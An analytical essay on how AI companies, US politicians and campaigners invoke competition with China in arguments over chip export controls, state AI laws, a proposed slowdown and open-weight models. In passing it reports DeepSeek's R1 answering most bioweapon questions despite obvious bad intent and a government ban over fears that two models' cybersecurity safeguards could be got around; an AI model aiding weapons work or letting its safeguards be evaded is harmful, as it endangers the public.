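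OpenAI (2025) returned to the infrastructure request that October in another letter to the White House, reporting that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the US only 51. Axios (2025) reported that the company wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year to close this "electron gap". OpenAI also used the letter to ask the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Urges US to Widen Chips Act Tax Credit*. The request attracted attention in November after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. She later said she had misspoken, and Altman denied wanting a bailout.

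The difference in electricity supply is large and is one of the easier parts of OpenAI's case to check. But it does not show that AI companies need all the extra power, or that taxpayers should help pay for their data centres. China's new power capacity serves its whole economy, which makes far more steel, cement and aluminium than the US does.

### OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of getting its abilities from American models. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft said that DeepSeek had trained the model partly on ChatGPT's outputs. A year later, on February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about this to the House committee on China. In it, OpenAI said that people at DeepSeek had used third-party routing services to hide where their requests came from, and that the company had relied on unauthorised resellers, according to FDD's *OpenAI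 Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American work. OpenAI also argued that developers who copy a model's abilities through distillation often don't copy its safeguards.

Only OpenAI can see the accounts that use its models, so outsiders have to take much of the memo on trust. The general charge has some independent support. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the same House committee in April 2026 that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations. This makes it very likely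 that distillation is common, but it is much less clear how many months of progress Chinese companies owe to it.

OpenAI's complaint is also in tension with its position on copyright, where it defends its right to learn from other people's work without asking them. The cases differ legally, because a company that distils ChatGPT breaks terms it agreed to when it opened an account, possibly under a false name. But authors who never agreed to OpenAI's use of their work could fairly say that it is free-riding too.

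In May 2026 Lehane (2026) asked congressional leaders to secure a reserve of chips, data centres and energy, like the national petroleum reserve, for running frontier models in government. He wrote that the American lead "cannot be taken for granted" and would matter only if the country could put its models to use. His best example was a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run an OpenAI model soon after the model's release because the machine was already in place. By then OpenAI had used the threat of losing the lead to China to argue for exemption from laws, the use of copyrighted data, tax relief, power stations and a government reserve of computing power, which would run models that OpenAI sells.

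### Amodei on DeepSeek and chips

Anthropic has drawn a narrower conclusion from the China-lead argument and held to it more consistently. In written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, Amodei recommended that the US secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the servers that hold finished models, to maintain its lead and keep the technology from dangerous users. He also asked for a testing and auditing system for powerful new models. Anthropic has continued to make both requests, with increasing emphasis on chips.

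The release of R1 challenged this position because a Chinese company had come close to the best American models, apparently with little money and despite export controls. Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. In January 2025, Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they now mattered even more.

Amodei began with scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training them. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Better methods and hardware also keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of ability. He guessed that this cost was falling about fourfold a year.

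Amodei compared DeepSeek's efficiency with the usual trend, in which a year of progress should make an equally good model about four times cheaper to train. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly a year earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, which Amodei estimated should halve the expected cost again. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet, so $6 million would match the trend if Sonnet had cost $48 million. Sonnet seems to have cost about that much or less, so DeepSeek was at best following the trend. DeepSeek's total spending was also far larger than $6 million. It reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion.

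Amodei then argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the need for chips, because companies value smarter models so highly that they spend any savings on training them. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the US and its allies would have such models for a time, in a "unipolar" world. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one.

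Amodei argued that smuggling doesn't defeat the export controls, because a buyer can hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth. He wanted the government to close the remaining gaps in the controls, starting with the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China.

The cost calculation was a good corrective to the panic over R1, which had cut Nvidia's share price by about 17%. Amodei's forecasts have been less accurate. He thought several companies could match the best reasoning models only because that kind of training was new and still cheap, and that this would soon change. He estimated that V3 performed about as well as American models 7 to 10 months older. Eighteen months later, Kimi K3 was probably four to six months behind American models. He can answer that China still had too many American chips, and there is evidence for that.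 But that makes the argument hard to test, because a strong Chinese model can be taken as evidence that export controls are too loose, and a weak one as evidence that they work.

The effect on a particular company of losing access to chips would be better evidence. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects it would release major models much less often without overseas computing, which supports Amodei's argument. But this is a forecast, and a company that wants the rules relaxed has some reason to make them sound harmful.

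The essay considers only two worlds, and doesn't mention a treaty or the possibility that the unipolar power might misuse its position or lose control of its own systems. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China’s access to AI chips is existentially important* objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one aren't the only choices. The essay's aim is to keep China's government from dominating militarily, and it doesn't claim that a lead would allow more time for safety work.

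### Anthropic in Washington and Davos

Anthropic (2025) sent its advice on the Action Plan to the White House a week before OpenAI did. Both companies warned about DeepSeek and promised to help preserve American leadership, but they disagreed about regulation. Anthropic wanted the government to build up its ability to test models, foreign and domestic, for dangerous uses. If the evidence showed critical risks to national security, Anthropic wanted the law to require developers to test for them. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most of the questions it was asked about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's bad intentions were obvious.

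Anthropic asked for a ban on H20 chip sales, more money for enforcement, and a requirement that high-risk countries sign anti-smuggling agreements before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The diffusion rule let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, while OpenAI wanted fewer countries in that tier. When Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) again argued for strict controls at the end of April, Nvidia publicly accused the company of telling tall tales about smuggling.

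Anthropic's other requests looked more like OpenAI's. It expected training a single frontier model to need about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts of new capacity for the AI industry by then. Anthropic, which sells AI, also proposed that the government find every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work. That covers almost all office work.

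The White House published its plan in July. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the parts on infrastructure and government use but argued that the US still needed strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. President Trump instead relaxed the controls, allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei called the decision "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

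Amodei gave a fuller explanation in a discussion with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which the World Economic Forum published as a podcast. Hassabis expected human-level AI in perhaps five to ten years and thought a somewhat slower pace might be good for society, if companies and countries could coordinate. Amodei expected it in one or two years but said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator said he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He said that if the US stopped selling China the chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

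At Davos, Amodei turned the China-lead argument into an argument about safety. He argued that export controls would remove the foreign rival, and the American companies could then agree to slow down. The second step is doubtful, because he named only the competitor who had just spoken in favour of a slower pace and left out OpenAI, xAI and Meta. American companies might also need the government's help to make such an agreement, since competition law restricts what rivals can arrange among themselves. Amodei offered no mechanism for reaching one. His reason for not slowing down would also apply for as long as China stayed close.

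### Why Nvidia wants to sell

Nvidia also says it wants America to lead, but by supplying the world's AI developers, including China's. At a trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. He thinks China will have advanced AI in any case, and that America is better off if developers there and elsewhere build it on American chips and software. If the US won't sell, he expects Chinese customers to buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips and compete with Nvidia around the world.

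Amodei partly accepts this. At Davos he allowed that if AI were like telecoms, it would make sense to spread American technology around the world and keep countries from building data centres with Huawei chips, but he said AI is much more significant. The North Korean comparison was meant to show that a sale can be good for an American supplier and terrible for American security. But it assumes that advanced chips are closer to weapons than to telephone exchanges, which is the point in dispute. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2027 should worry about every chip China gets before then, while someone who expects gradual change over decades should worry more about who supplies the world's hardware in 2040.

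Huang's argument is strongest over that longer period, because controls do give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. It is weaker for the next few years, because Huawei made too few chips to replace most of those that Chinese companies were missing. Dependence on Nvidia also didn't stop DeepSeek from building a competitive model. That dependence gives the US some influence, but only if the US is willing to cut off supplies, and the chips China already has would keep working.

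The terms of the H200 decision were meant to satisfy both sides. According to the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2026), Nvidia had to certify that there were enough chips for American customers, and Chinese buyers could not use the chips for military purposes. The second condition is hard to enforce. By November 2026 the government was tightening the rules on overseas data centres, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that American AI companies were also cracking down on the methods their Chinese rivals had relied on.

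Meanwhile, congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico in October that OpenAI had stopped pushing for chip controls on China (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips and has invested in it, which could explain the silence but doesn't prove that it was the reason.

### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's argument resembles Nvidia's but concerns the rest of the world more than China. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, criticised the diffusion rule because its limits on middle-tier countries might push them towards Chinese suppliers. In May he told a Senate committee that the race would depend above all on whose technology other countries adopted most widely. Microsoft builds data centres in many of those countries.

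In its advice to the White House that March, Google asked for export rules that were easier on American cloud providers, one federal framework in place of different state laws, and copyright exceptions for training, all of which other companies had also requested. Hassabis, by contrast, called for international minimum safety standards in his discussion with Amodei, although he said at Davos that Chinese technology was only months behind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Meta used competition with China to argue for American open-weight models.

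### Interests and arguments

| Company | Premise | Main requests | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The American lead is small, and China means to overtake it | Exemption from state laws; fair use; support for power and data centres | Fewer legal risks, cheaper computing, government contracts |
| Anthropic | Chips decide whether China can match American models | Tighter chip controls; federal testing; more power | Weaker Chinese competitors, government contracts |
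| Nvidia | America leads if the world builds AI on American hardware | Permission to sell chips to China | Sales in a market Huang valued at $50 billion |
| Microsoft | America leads if other countries adopt its technology | No chip caps for friendly countries | Cloud business abroad |
| Google | Heavy rules would weaken American companies | Lighter export rules; one federal framework; copyright exceptions | Cloud business, fewer legal risks |

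When a company benefits from an argument, its support is weaker evidence that the argument is right, which is a reason to check it. Nvidia would probably oppose export controls even if they worked perfectly, while Anthropic would gain from them even if they did nothing for safety. Companies also tend to leave out inconvenient facts and alternatives, as OpenAI did when it discussed copyright without mentioning payment. But a company's interest doesn't make its claims false. The number of chips China needs to train a frontier model doesn't depend on who states it, and the companies often know more about such things than their critics do.

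Motives can also be mixed. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) noted that Amodei was attacking the sales of one of his own investors. Two months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. A company that only wanted to please its backers would have kept quiet. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and with everyone for chips, so it could gain more from the controls than it risked by annoying Nvidia.

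Even if China had no AI industry, OpenAI would still want fair use, tax credits and freedom from state laws, and Anthropic would still want power stations and government customers. These may be good policies, but China's progress is only a small part of the case for them. The case for chip controls depends much more directly on the Chinese threat, and so does Nvidia's case against them, since without the threat there would be no controls to oppose. Compulsory testing differs from these other requests because it would restrict the company that asked for it. Of the two submissions from March 2025, only Anthropic's supported it, and only once the government had evidence of critical risks.

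## How have politicians and campaigners used the China-lead argument?

In American politics, people mostly use the China-lead argument to oppose rules on AI. When someone proposes a safety law, opponents reply that it would let China win. The argument depends on three claims, which are that the law would slow American companies, that China would then overtake them, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the law addresses. Speakers tend to treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a law could slow American companies without letting China overtake them.

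The second claim is partly arithmetic. If American companies are L months ahead, a law cuts their speed by a fraction s, and Chinese companies keep moving at the old American pace, the lead runs out after L/s months. With a lead of five months, roughly what Kimi K3 implied, a law that slows American companies by 10% would use up the lead in 50 months, while a complete halt would use it up in five. A law that adds a month of testing before each release would shorten the lead by about one month in total, if work on the next model continues during testing. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that "China will overtake us" is a much better objection to a moratorium than to a testing requirement.

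### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test for catastrophic risks before release, and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

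Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of SB 1047 called the bill vague and said it would hurt start-ups and open-source developers and let China take the lead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it premature and feared that it would stifle American advances. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that a clear federal framework would help the US keep its advantage over "countries like China", whereas SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state.

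All of this concerns the first claim, that the law would slow companies down. In its letter, OpenAI doesn't estimate the delay or explain how a delay in California would put China in front. Its better argument, that federal agencies know far more than a state does about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, didn't depend on China.

Wiener replied the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill. He pointed out that leaving California wouldn't help a company, since the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, and that the industry had made the same threat over California's data privacy law without carrying it out. He added that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to do the safety evaluations the bill required. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz described most of the requirements as having a safety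 policy, telling the state what it was and then following it. The law would have slowed the companies very little unless they were failing to keep their safety promises.

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. Two years later, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

The State Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His veto message (Newsom, 2024) didn't mention China. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was presumably thinking about competition, but the record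 doesn't show that the China objection led to the veto.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco, but this is only a weak test of the forecasts about SB 1047, because SB 53 requires less of developers.

### Vance in Paris

On February 11, 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the US with American chips.

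Vance's argument was as much about allies as about speed. He warned them against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes, an evident reference to China, and gave surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples. He said a country that accepted it would be chaining itself to an authoritarian master. He also suggested that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would protect the public or the company.

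His evidence for the first claim came mainly from Europe, where he said privacy and online content laws had imposed heavy compliance costs on smaller companies. That is a fair complaint about some laws, but we can't infer from it what a test for dangerous capabilities would cost a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. He offered little evidence for the second claim. The US and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. The declaration was not binding and could hardly have slowed anyone. Both governments soon removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes.

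Vance was less certain in a New York Times interview that May. Asked whether the US could pause if AI became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. This is a stark version of the third claim, but Vance treated the second, about what China would do, as an open question.

### The fight over state laws

Also in May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was the measure's chief advocate in the Senate. He argued that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by copying European regulation. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected that Congress offered nothing to replace the laws it would suspend. Amodei acknowledged the worry about competing with China but called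 a ten-year ban far too blunt. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

The supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. In November, Trump wrote that without a single federal standard in place of 50 state ones, China would "easily catch us in the AI race". Congress left the measure out, so in December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found that Congress was still divided and had no firm plans the following September.

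Supporters of the 2025 proposal complained that state laws conflicted, as OpenAI had. That is a reason for a federal standard, but the proposal would have removed state rules without adding one. Supporters never showed that existing state laws had delayed a frontier model by any particular amount, let alone by enough for China to take the lead.

Investors and executives also used the argument in elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for large developers. The group said that laws like his would slow American progress and make it possible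 for China to win. New York's governor signed a weakened version of the act that December.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and chip controls on China and opposes blocking state laws without a strong federal replacement. Voters could therefore hear one side say that beating China required fewer rules and the other say it required stricter ones, at least for exporters.

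### China as a reason for safety rules

The same fear can support measures that safety advocates want for other reasons. Export controls limit how many developers can train very powerful models. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect model weights from theft, which keeps them from criminals as well as from the Chinese government. Wiener cited endorsements from two former defence officials, including a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and argued that testing models for catastrophic uses could only strengthen national security. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that American companies guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically giving them to Beijing. If he was right, a research lead would be worth little without better security.

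Distillation has attracted similar attention. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). In September he told Congress that Chinese companies were distilling American closed models. Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026) reports that he proposed more American open-source AI in response, a remedy that would do nothing to keep powerful models away from careless users.

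Invoking China doesn't guarantee success, even for measures aimed directly at China. The Senate's version of the 2025 defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress dropped it from the final bill. Congress also dropped the plan to block state laws. Supporters of both measures had cited competition with China.

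Safety advocates disagree about whether to make this appeal. Those who do can point out that politicians who don't take loss of control seriously will still listen to it. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) reports that Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who chairs the group Humans First, called for guardrails that protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win". Security rules and chip controls may also be worth having whatever one thinks of the race. For example, a developer can't keep a promise to withhold a model if anyone can steal it.

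Others think the appeal defeats its own purpose. The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. In October 2024 he called Amodei's strategy of a democratic lead a delusion, arguing that no country could win a race to build systems that nobody knew how to control. A politician who has learned from safety advocates that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe can also use that argument against the next safety law. Chip controls and weight security mostly avoid this problem because they slow American model developers very little. A proposal to slow American developers does face this problem, as happened in September 2026.

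### September 2026

Bessent had taken a firm position before the argument over a slowdown began. In June he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be no day after tomorrow (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

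Amodei published his call to slow down on September 12. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access inside the company and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Amodei didn't reject the China-lead argument. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that he also wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation, and that he told CBS News his plan's toughest dilemma was what to do if China refused to slow down.

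House Speaker Mike Johnson was under pressure to call members back from recess to pass a safety law. He said on CNN that Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" because it would let China overtake the US. On NBC he accepted the need for guardrails but said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. He also raised objections unrelated to China, saying that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress was less qualified than they were to judge (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). On September 15 he told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. But he also called for independent auditors and transparency from developers, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

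Johnson was therefore answering a stronger proposal than Amodei had made, and he accepted part of what Amodei did propose. An auditor or a transparency rule might take up some staff time and perhaps delay a company by a few weeks. By the arithmetic above, that delay would be much shorter than a five-month lead.

In Ireland that weekend, Trump told reporters that America was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for warning of things he said wouldn't happen. On September 14 he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reports that he also complained of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China. The same day, on a call with Nvidia's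 Jensen Huang at a conference, he called the warnings a hoax and said that robots weren't going to take over the world.

In a CNBC interview on September 21, Bessent refused to give AI companies what he called a liability shield and said they could slow down "any time they want to", according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had already told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Sacks suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and pointed out that Anthropic would face large liability claims if its models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

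These positions are hard to reconcile, because China would gain as much ground if the leading American companies all slowed down by choice as it would if a law made them. Johnson and Bessent may have expected the companies to slow down only a little, or not at all, without a law. A voluntary slowdown is also easier to reverse than a law. But then they are objecting to legal compulsion, and the argument about China adds little. Sacks was right that any one company could slow down alone, but a joint slowdown required the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for.

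The administration had also slowed an American company itself. In June it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar, it had to use export control law because no AI safety law existed. China's Kimi K3, released the following month, was still behind. Two weeks is a short test, but it shows that the government could interrupt the leading American company without China taking the lead.

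The evidence for the three claims that September was uneven. The first needed no proof, because a moratorium would slow American companies by definition. For the second, speakers mostly relied on the general knowledge that China was close behind, which is true and makes Johnson's warning about a long, one-sided halt plausible. They didn't say how long a halt would have to last for China to catch up, or whether its shortage of chips would delay that. The main evidence in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) is that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, which is a good measure of which models people use but a very poor guide to who would build superintelligence first.

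The third claim matters most but got the least support. Bessent asserted that nothing else would matter if China won. He also cited warnings from inside the AI companies of a 10% chance of extinction, but he used them to argue about liability and didn't compare the two dangers. Trump thought that winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He would need to explain how being first makes a system easier to control. Trump also called the danger a hoax. If it is, almost any loss to China would outweigh it, and his real disagreement with Amodei is about the danger rather than about China.

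Bessent was willing to deal with Beijing on some matters despite the competition. The day before the CNBC interview, he had proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

### The proposed ban and the November elections

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason objected that the definitions would make some existing AI illegal, a complaint about drafting and scope rather than China.

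Johnson's objection to a moratorium applies much better to this bill than to Amodei's proposal. The first claim is true because the bill is meant to stop American companies. With a lead of about five months, the second could come true within a year unless China also stopped or ran out of chips. Supporters of a ban can still reject the third claim by arguing, as Tegmark does, that nobody could control what the winner built. But a ban in one country wouldn't stop others from building it, so supporters would still need an agreement with China.

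Before the congressional elections that November, Trump told voters not to "kill the golden goose" by resisting data centres, and said that China would gain most from a slowdown. But 61% of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their own community, according to a poll cited in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). Candidates of both parties campaigned on the more immediate issues of job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale, and Democrats won both houses.

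Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety rules did well. It found little sign that the issue of AI decided many races outside some local contests, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the China-lead argument. Voters were also angry about the war with Iran and the price of petrol.

The ban had not become law by early December. By then, Casar had named a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, as a priority for the new Congress, while Sanders kept calling for a pause. Any such law would still need Trump's signature.

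## Should American open-weight models be built to beat Chinese ones?

Most of the politicians and companies described so far measure America's lead by its best models, which are closed. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, researcher Nathan Lambert and, since 2025, the White House have argued that the lead in open-weight models matters too, because companies, universities and foreign governments build on models they can download and alter. Chinese developers now hold that lead. The proposed remedy is for Americans to give away better models than Chinese developers do, which is hard to combine with keeping the best models closed and well ahead.

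### Zuckerberg's letter

Zuckerberg made his case in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published alongside Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. He expected AI to develop as operating systems had. Large companies once developed their own closed versions of Unix, but the open-source Linux eventually won because so many people could adapt and improve it. He also acknowledged that releasing Llama served Meta's interests. Meta sells advertising rather than access to models, so giving Llama away lost it little, and he didn't want the company to depend on a rival's closed model as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps.

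Zuckerberg thought that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because the weights fit on a thumb drive, America's adversaries are good at espionage, and most technology companies guard their secrets badly. A closed policy would therefore leave the best models with a few large companies and hostile governments, while start-ups and universities went without. He also thought openness was safer, because institutions with a lot of computing power could keep criminals in check as long as both had models of the same generation.

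A month earlier, Aschenbrenner had also started from the premise that security was poor, but he concluded that the companies should guard their weights better, which seems more natural. A thief may fail or get only an old model, whereas publishing the weights guarantees that every government and criminal can have them. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that it hadn't authorised this use, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant beside China's own spending on AI. The old Llama probably was irrelevant, but that is an awkward defence for a company that wants American open models to set the world's standard.

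A year after the letter, Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that the risks of superintelligence might require Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*). By the summer of 2026, Meta's best model was closed.

### The Action Plan, ATOM and gpt-oss

As Zuckerberg was retreating from open models, the government began promoting them. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The plan called for "leading open models founded on American values", FedScoop reported, because such models could become global standards in business and academic research. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) said that some in the administration worried about how much China was gaining from knowledge Americans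 shared. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the policy a surprise and a possible opportunity for middle powers such as Britain.

The plan didn't settle who would train these models, so on August 4 Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) to answer that. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he asked for at least one American laboratory, and preferably several, devoted to open models and equipped with 10,000 or more of the best AI chips. He counted five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one, while America relied on Meta alone. He wanted models at the frontier of performance, plus a family of smaller ones, with the training data and code published along with the weights. Lambert worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that builds models this way,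 so he was also seeking support for his own line of work.

OpenAI released gpt-oss the next day in two sizes, of about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. As Lambert pointed out, it was the company's first open language model since GPT-2. Earlier that year, after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Altman had said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. But OpenAI kept its best model, GPT-5, closed when it launched two days after gpt-oss. Publishing a useful model that is weaker than the one it sells is probably the easiest way for a closed company to take part in both contests.

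### How the models compare in late 2026

Americans have more open models to choose from than in 2025. Meta returned to open weights on October 15, 2026 with the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, and the start-up Reflection AI released the 501-billion-parameter Beam a day later. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that, by the companies' own figures, neither matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at a command line. Reflection is competing on cost instead, by training Beam to finish a task with less text. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, describes the launch as a challenge to a Chinese model then four months old.

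Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, is much stronger. Customers had told the company they wanted an open-weight model from an American provider, as reported by Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its main competitors, mostly from its own test runs:

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
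|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 77.9 | 63.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 69.5 | 36.9 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 74.2 | 46.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 67.3 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 56.6 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Beam | Reflection (US) | 42.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 26.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
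| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US, closed) | 75.2 | 65.2 | 70.2 | 78.7 |

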